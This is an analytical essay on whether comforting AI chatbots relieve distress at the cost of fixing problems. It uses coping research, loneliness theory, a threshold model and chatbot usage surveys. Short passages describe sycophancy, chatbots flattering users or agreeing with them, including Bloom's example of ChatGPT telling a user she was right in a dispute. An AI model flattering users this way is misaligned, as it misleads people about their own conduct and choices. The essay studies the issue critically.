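# When AI Assistance Makes a Problem Easier to Bear Instead of Solving It

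## Relieving a problem and solving it

AI systems can help people solve a problem or make it easier to live with. Most people want both, and most of the time there is nothing wrong with either. The worry about comfort is that distress pushes people to change bad situations, so a technology that takes the distress away may leave more of those situations unchanged.

Suppose a worker's manager humiliates her in front of colleagues and cuts her shifts when she objects. Every evening she tells a chatbot about her day. The replies are patient and sympathetic, and after half an hour she feels better and can sleep. A year later she is still in the job, the manager treats her the same way, and no one has told his superiors.

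The harm in this case, which includes lost wages and a stalled career, can change separately from how bad the problem feels to the person who has it. *Relief* is help that makes the problem feel less bad but leaves it in place. *Repair* is help or action that removes or shrinks the problem itself. The same chatbot could have helped with repair, for instance with a dated log of incidents, a complaint or some job applications. Another job would repair her problem, though not that of whoever takes over her shifts. The two categories overlap slightly, because long distress damages health and relief therefore removes some real harm, but relief still leaves the manager in place.

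Psychologists have used a closely related distinction since about 1980. *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter* (Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues, 1986) defines coping as a person's changing efforts to manage demands that tax or exceed their resources. It gives coping two main functions: regulating distress (emotion-focused coping) and changing the situation that causes it (problem-focused coping). The worker's evening chats are emotion-focused, while her log and complaint are problem-focused. These categories don't match relief and repair exactly, because an effort counts as coping whether or not it succeeds. If the personnel department discards her complaint, she has still engaged in problem-focused coping, even though it repaired nothing.

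Folkman and colleagues decline to call either sort of coping good or bad in advance. In one of their earlier studies, both sorts appeared in over 98% of the stressful encounters that middle-aged men and women reported. In another, both appeared in an average of 96% of students' reports of how they coped with an exam. Since nearly everyone does some of each, the worker is probably both soothing herself and acting on the problem. The open question is whether more soothing leads to less action.

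The answer ought to depend on whether she can change her situation. In the earlier research, people relied more on problem-focused coping when they judged a situation changeable and on emotion-focused coping when they didn't. *The Coping Circumplex Model*, a paper on the structure of coping, credits Lazarus and Folkman with the idea of "goodness of fit", which holds that people should adjust better when their way of coping matches the control they have. If the manager owns the only firm in town, the evening chats may be the best response available. The paper also cites studies in which an active style went with better outcomes even where people felt little control, so the rule is rough. She would also be matching her coping to her own estimate of her control, and a long run of soothing conversations might lower that estimate until she judges that she "had to accept" something she could have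 changed. This is conjecture, since the coping studies of the 1980s long predate today's AI chatbots.

In the 1986 study, researchers interviewed 75 married couples monthly about the most stressful event of the previous week and had them judge how it had turned out. The researchers point out that a person can rate an outcome as good even if the problem is unsolved, so long as she feels she managed as well as could be expected. This matters for AI assistance because a person's satisfaction doesn't show whether her problem was solved or only became easier to bear. The study's scale for seeking social support also combines the two kinds of help, counting both talking to someone "who could do something concrete about the problem" and accepting sympathy.

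### The argument in five premises

Tauchnitz (2026), a senior researcher at the University of Lucerne's Institute of Social Ethics, applies the worry to politics in an essay for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, a collection from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. She distinguishes adaptive resilience, the capacity to keep functioning under pressure, from agency-based resilience, the capacity to contest and reshape the conditions one is adapting to. If AI systems continuously buffer frustration and unease, she writes, people "may lose the impetus to demand change." She grants that people without adaptive resilience break under stress. She also insists that the danger is not hypothetical, but her only support, that political participation already competes with fatigue and convenience, is thin.

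Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Felt cost prompts people to fix problems.
2. Some AI assistance lowers felt cost without repair.
3. Systems built to satisfy users drift towards such assistance.
4. People and institutions then do less to fix the problem.
5. The loss outweighs the comfort.

*Preference satisfaction* is the degree to which people get what they want, and developers often use it as the target for an AI system. A *recommender system* is software that picks which posts, videos or products each user sees, usually based on that user's past behaviour. A *companion chatbot* is a conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Sycophancy does not always bring relief, and can instead push someone towards action. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026),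 a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a model agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan sounds right.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. Felt cost might not prompt repair. A frightened and exhausted worker may be unable to write a complaint, in which case lowering the felt cost would free her to do it. Relief might be real but short, with her anger back the next morning. Developers might train for how users fare over months, or find that people who stay stuck cancel their subscriptions. Relief would then remain an occasional side effect instead of becoming more common. The worker might have stayed anyway because she had rent to pay, in which case the chatbot changed only her evenings. Her employer might also learn about the manager from an audit instead of a complaint.

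The last premise is a comparison, and it helps to write it down. Let $p_0$ be the chance of repair without the relief, $p_1$ the chance with it, $H$ the harm that repair would remove and $R$ the worth of the comfort. The premise holds only when

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,H > R.$$

Nothing can repair a bereavement, so both chances are zero and comfort only helps. If people fix more problems when they are calmer, $p_1$ exceeds $p_0$ and the left side is negative. The worker's case is harder because $H$ includes what her colleagues suffer under the same manager. Since $R$ is mostly hers, the tradeoff can be good for her but bad for the shift as a whole.

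### Loss of skill, deception and addiction

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI risks that its authors think others overlook, covers deskilling and addiction. Both are easy to confuse with the worry that AI will make a problem easier to bear instead of solving it, but a small change to the worker's case shows how they differ.

In the original case, she knows the conduct is abusive, could write the complaint tonight, and could close the app, but she is less moved to act than she was. This differs from loss of skill, deception and addiction. She would have lost a skill if the chatbot had written all her difficult emails for years and she could no longer put a complaint together. She would have been deceived, or at least mistaken, if its replies had convinced her that every manager in the trade behaves like hers. If she wanted to stop the nightly sessions, tried, and couldn't, that would look like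 addiction.

The remedies differ too. Practice can restore a skill, a correction can fix a false belief, and limits on use may help with a compulsion, but none of these would bring back the worker's anger. Nobody has lied to her, and if asked whether the product helps, she would truthfully say yes. Real cases will often be mixed, since one quick way to soothe someone is to tell her something untrue. If the worker eventually stops wanting a decent manager, she has what philosophers call an adaptive preference, a want that has changed to fit poor options.

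### How much chatbot use is emotional

The argument would matter little if hardly anyone used chatbots the way the worker does. Published counts of such use differ by more than a factor of ten.

Emotional use accounts for a small share of ChatGPT messages. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues ran automated classifiers over a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. Relationships and personal reflection, the topic closest to the worker's evening conversations, made up 1.9% of messages. ChatGPT then handled roughly 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% is close to 50 million a day. OpenAI's summary of the same study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, also divides usage by the user's aim, with 49% asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*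 (2026) defines expressing as sharing views or feelings without seeking information or action. The 11% includes a good deal of play, and it excludes the worker's messages on any night when she ends with "what should I do?", because that would count as asking.

Newer counts haven't overturned this. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August when ChatGPT had more than a billion users, found that the same three practical topics still lead and that images and other media are growing fastest. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of those, 26% concerned work and careers, and 12% concerned relationships. All career guidance, including advice about abusive managers, therefore makes up about 1.5% of Claude conversations.

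The share is larger when measured by people instead of messages. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that, in a February survey of US adults, 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who used them to search for information. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those 65 and over. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) gives a share of 27% among adult internet users, using a broader definition that includes life advice and role-play. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had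 turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. The share was higher, almost half, among users in severe psychological distress.

Much of the difference between these estimates comes from how the questions were worded and which group each percentage is based on. Pew's 10% is a share of all adults, while Gawel's third is a share of AI users only. Someone who confides in a chatbot once a month also counts as much as a daily user in a survey but barely affects the share of messages. The surveys are probably more useful for the argument about relief, since one comforting conversation might be enough to make someone put off a complaint.

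A third kind of evidence, from Reddit, deserves more caution. *Brainrot* cites surveys by Zao-Sanders that rank therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI in 2025, but those surveys rely mainly on what people disclose anonymously on Reddit, where few people post about routine uses such as fixing a spreadsheet. Reddit may be more useful for tracking trends. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rise from 0.7% of the forum in January 2023 to 3.0% in the later period.

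Counting conversations by their purpose may also underestimate how often people get emotional support from chatbots. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that this support is often a by-product of using general-purpose chatbots for ordinary tasks. The worker might ask for help with the shift rota and end up talking about the man who wrote it.

These figures don't distinguish relieving a problem from solving it, and dividing uses into emotional and practical is a poor substitute for that distinction. A chat about feelings can lead to a solution. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found that some Reddit users rehearse difficult conversations with chatbots as well as using them to process emotions. A practical request can bring relief without solving the problem, as when the worker wants a polite answer to her manager's midnight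 message. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. Its questionnaire covers how important it was to people to feel heard or calm down, and has separate questions about solving a problem and about preparing to talk with someone or seek professional support.

It is harder to find out what people do afterwards. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 59% of those who use AI for companionship agree that it gives them the support they need, but they could agree whether or not they had made any progress on their problems. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts limit what its researchers can learn about how people acted later. The South Korean reporter 김 (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, describes a poll of 1,110 young jobseekers that did cover this. It found that 70% had confided in generative AI, and 76% of those had put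 its advice into practice. That doesn't fit well with the idea that AI leaves users soothed and passive, although someone who followed advice to wait would count the same as someone who followed advice to resign.

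## Discomfort as a signal, and the threshold for acting

The first premise, that discomfort prompts people to fix problems, has its clearest support in physical pain. A few people are born unable to feel pain. According to Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, damage accumulates in their skin and joints, leading to deformity, trouble moving and early death. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain without Anhidrosis*, a dental case report, describes an Egyptian boy who hurt his little toe while playing at the age of three. He never complained, the toe became infected, and he lost it. Doctors diagnosed his condition only after that. Because he felt no pain, nobody treated the injury early, when treatment might have been as simple as cleaning a cut.

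Most of the protection comes from the small movements that people with normal sensation keep making to take pressure off their joints and skin. People without normal sensation lack the motive to make them. Nesse and Schulkin also describe people who lost sensation through leprosy, some of whom burn their fingers to the bone while smoking, even though they presumably know that a lit cigarette can burn them. The worker in the earlier example knows that her manager's conduct is abusive, but the leprosy cases are a reason to doubt that knowing this is enough to make her act once her distress has gone.

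An evening with a chatbot, though, is more like taking a painkiller than losing all sense of pain, and people often take painkillers without coming to harm. Different unpleasant feelings also prompt different behavior. Nesse and Schulkin cite a large body of work in which failing efforts bring on low mood, which then leads people to wait, change strategy or give up the goal. If the personnel department has already rejected two of the worker's complaints, feeling worse may make her less likely to write a third.

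### Bloom's case for loneliness

The late neuroscientist John Cacioppo extended the functional account of pain to loneliness. In his theory, loneliness drives people back towards others as hunger drives them towards food. Isolation was dangerous for most of human history, so people evolved to find it unpleasant.

In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, Bloom (2025) builds on Cacioppo to make the best-known version of the worry that relieving discomfort removes the reason to act. Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, calls loneliness "corrective feedback". It pushes people to text a friend or open a dating app, and to treat the friends they have better by managing their own moods and taking an interest in what others say. AI companions that took away the pain would also take away this motivation. "If loneliness were painless, we might settle into isolation,"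 he writes. He cites boredom as a precedent, since it used to prompt people to learn or build something and phones have made it rare. He says that relieving boredom with word games is like satisfying hunger with sweets.

Bloom, who earlier co-wrote a paper called "In Praise of Empathic A.I.", thinks that refusing to explore artificial company can come close to cruelty when human attention is so scarce. He worries most about the young, and he makes an exception to his argument for people who can't act on the signal, especially the elderly and the cognitively impaired, whose loneliness "just causes needless suffering". In the Nautilus interview *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), he gives the example of an 80-year-old with dementia whose family never visits and whom a chatbot would talk to for hours. As with bereavement, the problem can hardly be repaired, so comfort does only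 good.

Bloom's essay combines two separate arguments. The first is that comfort removes a motive to act, and the second is that chatbots flatter their users, who then never learn that they are dull or in the wrong. He imagines a teenager who can't tell when he is boring people because his AI companion always seems captivated, and he mentions that ChatGPT assured a friend she was right in a dispute with a colleague. Flattery could misinform users and keep them from learning skills even if loneliness hurt as much as ever. Bloom suggests asking the chatbot for more pushback, which would partly remedy the flattery but wouldn't restore the lost motive. A blunt, honest companion might relieve loneliness even better than a fawning one, because its company would feel more like a friend's.

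Bloom uses evolutionary reasoning and analogies to argue that people who find comfort in a chatbot may lose the motive to seek company, but he has no data on whether they go on to see fewer friends. The trials of companion chatbots discussed later address that question. Bloom also observes that people still meet for drinks and go on dates despite having many easy distractions, which is some evidence against the strongest version of his view.

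### When loneliness makes people withdraw

The second half of Cacioppo's theory fits the first premise less well. According to *Affective Neuroscience of Loneliness*, a review of the field, the theory treats loneliness as a response that helps in the short term but does damage in the long term. *All the Lonely People*, a review of research on loneliness and work, sets out the steps. A lonely person tries to reconnect, and if that works, the feeling fades. If it keeps failing, the person becomes alert to signs of rejection and starts to expect them, then withdraws or acts defensively. Other people respond in kind, and the person ends up lonelier than before.

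*Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* notes that lonely people still desire social interaction even though they tend to anticipate rejection. People caught in this loop feel strong discomfort and badly want to repair the problem, but what they do makes it worse. Nesse and Schulkin quote Darwin, who thought suffering was well adapted to make a creature guard against sudden evils, but wrote that when it lasts it "causes depression and lessens the power of action".

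The evidence for each step is uneven. In *A Moment Versus a Lifetime*, a 2025 interview study, about a third of the chronically lonely participants attributed their loneliness partly to high social sensitivity or overthinking. One 24-year-old woman said, "I overthink every conversation I've had." This fits the theory, but these are self-reports, and two thirds of the group didn't mention either cause. *Loneliness is not associated with attention interference of negative social information*, also from 2025, directly tested whether such information disrupts lonely people's attention more than other people's, as it should if they are constantly watching for rejection. The researchers found no such link across four studies. Lonely people might still interpret what they notice more negatively, so the loop could still exist, but the idea that they constantly watch for rejection looks doubtful.

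*This too shall pass?*, a study from August 2026, treats the two responses as competing motives that loneliness can set off at any time. One is to restore or substitute for missing relationships, and the other is to protect oneself by avoiding people. The study found that how long people expect the feeling to last influences whether they prefer reconnection or solitude. Substitution matters for Bloom's argument because a lonely person who opens a companion app is responding to the signal, as a hungry person who eats sweets is responding to hunger. Loneliness can therefore work properly as a signal and still lead people to relieve the feeling without restoring the missing relationships.

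If the withdrawal account is even roughly right, Bloom's exception should depend on whether loneliness still moves a person towards others, rather than on age, which is only a rough guide to that. A widower of 80 who can phone people and take the bus may be able to act on his loneliness, while the woman of 24 who dissects every conversation may not. Comforting her would do little to reduce her motivation, and might even make the next conversation less frightening. The argument from loneliness is strongest for someone who has recently moved city, feels the lack of friends sharply, and would otherwise have joined a group by the end of the month.

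### Alarms that are usually false

Painkillers are often safe, and so are many drugs that block fever, vomiting or anxiety. This is odd if the responses they block are useful. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains it by comparing the cost of responding with the cost of failing to respond. Let $C_R$ be the cost of the response, $C_D$ the cost of the danger if the person does nothing, and $p_D$ the probability that the danger is present. If the response gives complete protection, it is worth making whenever

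$$p_D > \frac{C_R}{C_D}.$$

His example is a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. Someone who follows this rule will flee even when a noise is almost 99% likely not to be a lion. Similarly, a smoke detector sensitive enough to catch every fire will also go off when someone burns toast.

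This is a serious defence of relief, because if most distress is a false alarm, soothing it mostly spares people pointless suffering. But ignoring an alarm that is usually false can still do more harm than good. Suppose a hundred noises each have exactly a 1% chance of being a lion. Running from all of them burns 10,000 calories. Ignoring all of them leads to one attack on average, a loss also equal to 10,000 calories. Ignoring them therefore saves no calories on average, even though 99 in 100 are false alarms, and ignoring noises with a higher chance of being a lion results in a net loss.

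So the gain from silencing alarms must come from elsewhere. Part of it is relief from suffering, which the calorie count leaves out. Natural selection favours traits that aid reproduction, whether or not they are comfortable, so a panic attack that barely reduced an ancestor's fitness can still be terrible to live through. The modern world may also be safer than the one in which the alarm evolved, and people can sometimes tell which alarms are false. In a short entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Nesse argues that blocking a defence brings a net benefit only if one can anticipate when the defence is needed. When doctors misjudge this, the harm can be drastic. Too much cough suppression after surgery can lead to pneumonia, and Nesse and Schulkin report that patients with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to wear out their joints faster.

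Suppose the worker gets a curt message on Sunday night asking her to come to the office in the morning, and she lies awake certain that she is about to lose her job. Her fear is a smoke alarm in Nesse's sense, a strong response to an uncertain danger. A chatbot that helps her sleep is useful here, since she can do nothing before Monday. Her anger after a year of humiliation is different, because it responds to a harm that is known and continuing. The smoke-detector principle covers a great deal of everyday worry, and may well cover most of what people bring to chatbots at night, but it gives no reason to think that soothing this kind of anger is harmless. An assistant that responds the same way in both cases will be wrong in one of them, and because it hears only her side, it may not be able to tell which case it is dealing with.

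Nesse also points out that responses such as fever and anxiety come in degrees and are often stronger than the situation needs. Reducing such a response is then safer than eliminating it, as long as what remains is above the person's threshold for acting.

### The region-beta paradox

An *action threshold* is the level of discomfort above which a person tries to fix a problem. A bad problem can therefore cause less total suffering than a mild one that never reaches the threshold. Psychologists call this the region-beta paradox, after an example about travel.

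In Wikipedia's *Region-beta paradox*, a woman walks at 3 miles an hour to any place within a mile and cycles at 15 miles an hour to anything farther away. She takes 20 minutes to reach a shop one mile away, but only 8 minutes to reach one two miles away. Any place between one and five miles away takes her less time than the one-mile walk. The nearer places make up region alpha, and the farther ones that she reaches sooner make up region beta. She loses time on the shorter trips because they never seem long enough to bother with the bicycle.

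Gilbert, Lieberman and colleagues (2004), in *The Peculiar Longevity of Things Not So Bad*, argued that emotions behave in the same way. Intense distress sets off psychological defences that reduce it, and mild distress doesn't, so the mild kind can last longer. They ran three studies of dislike for a person who had done something hurtful:

1. Participants predicted that the more they disliked the offender at first, the longer the dislike would last.
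2. They predicted that they would go on disliking someone who hurt them a lot for longer than someone who hurt them a little. The opposite happened.
3. They predicted that dislike for someone who hurt them a lot would outlast dislike for someone who hurt another person a lot. Again the opposite happened.

Wilson and Gilbert, two members of the team, describe one experiment from this work in a review of how people predict their feelings. Participants received an unflattering assessment of their personality from another participant. Half expected to meet that person shortly, and half believed they never would. People who only imagined the situation said the insult would feel worse if they were about to meet the person, but those who actually received it felt better when they expected a meeting. Wilson and Gilbert's explanation is that an insult from someone people are about to meet is threatening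 enough to make them find excuses for it ("I bet he didn't mean it"), while an insult from someone they will never meet is too minor to prompt that effort.

These studies concern psychological defences against dislike, and none measured whether anyone acted on the offence. In the terms used here, the intense insult triggered relief, since participants felt better while the insult remained unresolved. That makes the paradox awkward evidence for the first premise. The worker has to face her manager every morning, which is the condition in which participants excused the person who insulted them. A severe humiliation might lead her to decide that he was under pressure from head office, while a smaller one keeps annoying her until she reports it.

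Applying the paradox to practical action is therefore an extension, although Wilson and Gilbert make it themselves. They compare a furnace that fails in midwinter with a screen door that has loose hinges. The owners call a contractor about the furnace at once but put up with the door for months or years, so the minor fault may cause more discomfort in the end. Wilson and Gilbert offer this as an illustration, without data. Most people will recognise the door, but the furnace differs from it in more than discomfort. A house without heat in winter is dangerous, and everyone in it will demand that somebody call the contractor.

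Two more experiments in the same review give conflicting evidence on whether natural relief gets in the way of repair. In the first, people rated nine art posters and took home their third or fourth favourite, which only some of them could swap during the following month. Those who couldn't swap later ranked their poster 0.71 places higher on average, while the rankings of those who could barely changed (a drop of 0.07). Relief came only when people could no longer swap, which is useful because their dissatisfaction lasted as long as it could still lead to a swap. A chatbot, by contrast, offers comfort whenever someone asks for it, including when they could still change their situation.

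In the other experiment, students failed to get an attractive job. Some were rejected by a single interviewer who asked barely relevant questions, and the rest by a panel of three who asked sensible ones. Ten minutes later, the first group was back to its usual mood, while the second felt even worse than at the start. Blaming the interviewer had presumably helped. So the students with better grounds for complaint had less distress to motivate one. The stakes were small in both experiments, and this one had only about 20 students in each group, but it gives a reason not to treat distress as a measure of how much needs fixing.

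### A model with one person and one threshold

A simple model shows when relief can leave a person worse off. A problem causes someone 10 units of discomfort a month. She can fix it permanently, but doing so imposes a one-time burden of 40 units, which covers the effort, risk and unpleasantness. She acts only if the discomfort she feels exceeds 8 units a month, in which case she acts immediately and the fix works.

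Without relief she feels the full 10 units a month, so she acts and bears the 40-unit burden of fixing the problem. If an assistant takes away 30% of the discomfort, she feels 7 units a month, which is below her threshold, and does nothing. Over a year she bears 84 units. She is more comfortable every month than she would have been with the untreated problem, but her total burden is more than twice that of fixing it.

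| Relief | Felt cost per month | Does she act? | Her cost over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Yes | 40 |
| 10% | 9 | Yes | 40 |
| 30% | 7 | No | 84 |
| 60% | 4 | No | 48 |
| 90% | 1 | No | 12 |

More relief can be less dangerous, as the last row shows. With 90% relief she also leaves the problem alone, but she suffers only 12 units of discomfort over the year, so on feelings alone she is 28 units better off than if she had fixed it. Relief does harm when it is between 20% and two thirds. Below 20%, her discomfort stays above the threshold and she acts. Above two thirds, a year of the problem is less unpleasant than fixing it. In between, she is like the woman who walks a mile when she owns a bicycle. The upper limit depends on the period, however. Even at one unit a month, the discomfort of leaving the problem alone exceeds that of fixing it after 40 months, and a bad job can last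 longer than that.

A far-sighted person would avoid the trap. With 30% relief she would compare 84 with 40 and fix the problem anyway, while with 90% relief she would compare 12 with 40 and sensibly leave it. Relief adds an option without removing any, so it can't make her worse off if her own feelings over the year are all that matters.

The threshold is a form of short-sightedness. Someone who looks only five months ahead will pay 40 units to escape a problem if it costs more than 8 a month, because five times 8 is 40. If the problem costs 10 a month, anyone who looks more than four months ahead will act without relief. With 30% relief, only those who look ahead about 5.7 months or more will. Mild relief therefore changes the behaviour of a narrow band of people, those who look between 4 and 5.7 months ahead. More short-sighted people would not have acted anyway, so relief only benefits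 them. With 90% relief, the band runs from 4 to 40 months and includes far more people, but they feel better for the first few years than if they had paid for the fix. The model does not estimate how many people fall in either band, and it assumes that distress never gets in the way of action, which a later section disputes.

The argument can also work without short-sightedness, if the person suffers harm she doesn't feel. Suppose the worker's job does her another 5 units of harm a month through lost wages and a stalled career, and that she decides by how she feels. With 90% relief, the year now does her 72 units of harm, 12 in discomfort and 60 in lost wages and career prospects, compared with 40 for the fix. Even if she plans years ahead, she will get this wrong as long as she considers only her feelings. The boy with the injured toe is the extreme case, with no discomfort and a large loss.

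The remaining possibility is harm to other people, where neither foresight nor an honest count of her own losses is enough to make her act. Suppose her colleagues lose the 5 units a month instead of her. With 90% relief, she loses 12 units over the year, less than the 40 she would lose by complaining, so it is in her own interest not to complain, even though her colleagues lose 60.

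## Getting used to a harm

In the one-threshold model, discomfort stays at 10 units a month for as long as the problem lasts, but feelings often fade without any help. *Hedonic adaptation* is the fading of an emotional response to a lasting change in circumstances. Like relief from a pill, a friend or a chatbot, it leaves the problem in place, but it happens unaided. If people soon got used to every misfortune, a soothing AI system would only make them feel calm sooner.

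Even that could matter, because many repairs take time to arrange. Suppose the worker's discomfort starts at 10 and falls by 5% a month, and she still acts only while it is above 8. She then has a little over four months to find a witness, a lawyer or another job before she stops wanting to act. With 10% relief, her discomfort starts at 9 and she has a little over two months, although the same relief did no harm when her discomfort never faded.

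### Explaining a bad event away

Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *Explaining Away*, divide adaptation into four steps. People attend to an event, react to it emotionally, explain it and then adapt. An event holds a person's attention while it matters to her and she doesn't understand it. To explain it, she has to find its cause and work out what it means for her goals and her picture of herself. She then thinks about the event less often and feels less when she does.

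Some of Wilson and Gilbert's best evidence comes from people who had a parent with Huntington's disease, a fatal illness, and took a test for the gene. After a year, those who had learned that they probably carried it were as happy as those who had learned that they probably didn't. People whose results were inconclusive were worse off than either group. Wilson and Gilbert suspect that the uncertainty kept these people thinking about the disease.

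An explanation may dull a feeling even when it adds no information. In a library, researchers handed out cards with a dollar coin attached. Some cards carried vague phrases such as "The Smile Society". Others carried the same phrases after the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?", which added nothing. Five minutes later, people who had received the question-and-answer version were in a worse mood than those who had received the other. Apparently, text that only looked like an explanation was enough to reduce some of the pleasure, and it might reduce some anger in the same way.

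If explanation speeds adaptation, a chatbot that helps someone make sense of a bad situation should speed it too. This is a prediction, since the experiments long predate such chatbots, but two studies that Wilson and Gilbert cite make it plausible. In one, the best predictor of recovery among depressed patients was how far they adopted the beliefs their therapist advocated, so an explanation can work when someone else supplies it. In the other, people who recalled an encounter that had made them angry reported a good deal of bad feeling unless they both viewed it from a distance and wrote about why they felt that way. A sympathetic chatbot could easily lead a user through both steps.

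According to Wilson and Gilbert, people adapt slowly to events that vary, because each new version needs explaining again. If the manager insults the worker in a new way every day, she may never get used to him on her own. A chatbot that explained each day's incident by bedtime might help her adapt, but that depends on the explanation. Learning that the cuts to her shifts may be unlawful gives her more reason to think about them. Being given five possible motives for the manager's behaviour might also slow her adaptation, since people find it harder to settle on an explanation when several are plausible.

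### What lasting dissatisfaction is good for

It is odd that people don't simply stay pleased with good things and get over bad ones. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for a reason with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. They gave their agents an internal reward $f$ with three parts:

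$$f = w_1\, r + w_2\,(r - Q) + w_3\,(r - \rho).$$

Here $r$ is the task's reward, $Q$ is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, and $\rho$ is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ determine how much each part counts. The middle part works like hedonic adaptation, because a reward counts for less once the agent expects it. The last part produces dissatisfaction whenever the reward falls short of the aspiration, no matter how familiar the shortfall is.

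The agents searched a seven-by-seven grid for food. Over 2,500 steps, the best agent that responded only to $r$ collected an average of 1,322 units of reward, and the best agent that responded only to the comparison with $\rho$ collected 2,097. For an agent with a high aspiration, every empty square falls short, so it tries squares it hasn't visited. An agent without an aspiration rates an empty square it has already seen no lower than a new one.

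The gap widened when the researchers moved the food every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the plain agent collected 840 units, the comparing agent 2,669, and an agent with both adaptation and comparison 2,846. A smaller version of the world shows why. In it, each future reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, so the plain agent comes to value the food square at $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ and takes a long time to leave after the food has gone. The agent with both adaptation and comparison values the square at only 1.04 and soon leaves.

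Dubey and colleagues didn't simulate relief, but it can be added to their formula as comfort of size $c$ at every step, whatever the agent does. This changes $f$ exactly as lowering the aspiration by $c/w_3$ would. In their example of an aspiration that is too low, with $\rho = -0.1$, an empty square feels mildly rewarding, and the agent will most likely never find the food.

More dissatisfaction wasn't always better. Agents with very high aspirations became so pessimistic about every square that they learned poor routes. When the researchers offered ten options of nearly equal value, comparison lowered the agents' internal reward without any benefit, just as misery wouldn't help the worker if every employer in town were like hers. A standard algorithm that tracks its uncertainty about each option beat the dissatisfied agents in an unchanging world with better and worse options, but did worse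 than they did after a sudden change. Dissatisfaction may therefore partly substitute for good planning. An assistant that kept reminding someone of options she hadn't tried might replace some of that dissatisfaction.

The programs are very simple, and the researchers treat $f$ as happiness only as an analogy. They warn against generalising from the results to real life. Still, the simulations give a reason why some discomfort might never fully fade from a mind, and studies of people can test whether it persists.

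### Harms that go on hurting

Psychologists long thought that people could adapt to almost anything. A famous 1978 study seemed to confirm this by finding that lottery winners were not significantly happier than a comparison group and that people with spinal-cord injuries rated their happiness above neutral. Many readers missed that the injured people were still significantly less happy than the comparison group, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* points out.

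Better evidence comes from national surveys that question the same people every year, both before and after a misfortune. The psychologist Lucas used two, one German and one British. People mostly got used to marriage within a couple of years, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*. In the 2007 review *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas concludes that unemployment and disability brought lasting drops in well-being, although people varied widely in how far they adapted. The initial drop can be large. Using British data from 2009 to 2018, Poole (2022) found that even a severe short-term disability lowered life satisfaction by about half a point on a seven-point scale in its first year.

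Poverty is a good test, because people often suppose that the poor get used to it. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) used interviews with almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. It counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median, and compared each person's life satisfaction while poor with their score beforehand. On a scale from 0 to 10, satisfaction was 0.23 points lower in the first year of poverty, 0.27 lower in the fifth and 0.21 lower after that. People who stay poor for five years differ from those who escape in one, which could have hidden some adaptation, but satisfaction was just as flat over time when the researchers looked only at long spells of poverty. In the same data, unemployment was associated with a score almost 0.7 points lower.

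Some people who seem to have adapted to a harm are doing better because their circumstances have improved. *Job displacement and subjective well-being*, a study of Americans who had lost their jobs, found that men's ratings of their lives recovered somewhat over the years. The pattern disappeared once the researchers controlled for the men's current employment, income and marital status, so the recovery reflected better circumstances rather than getting used to bad ones. Women's daily stress and sadness, however, eased over time in a way that fits adaptation. Survey ratings are also hard to compare over time, because someone who has been ill for years may give a 7 out of 10 to a life she would once have called a 5.

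Even a less serious harm, such as noise, can go on hurting people. Wilson and Gilbert describe interviews with people living near a new highway, 4 and 16 months after it opened. The residents found the noise slightly more annoying at the second interview. People get used to predictable sounds, such as a ticking clock, but a lorry passing at an unpredictable hour catches their attention each time.

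Bad weather also keeps hurting people after they stop mentioning it. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. It measured how the number of tweets about the weather in each county and week changed when temperatures departed from the local average for 1981 to 1990. Unusual cold in a cold season led people to tweet more about the weather, but not where it had recurred for more than about five years. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier. Unusual heat in humid places stopped attracting comment even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

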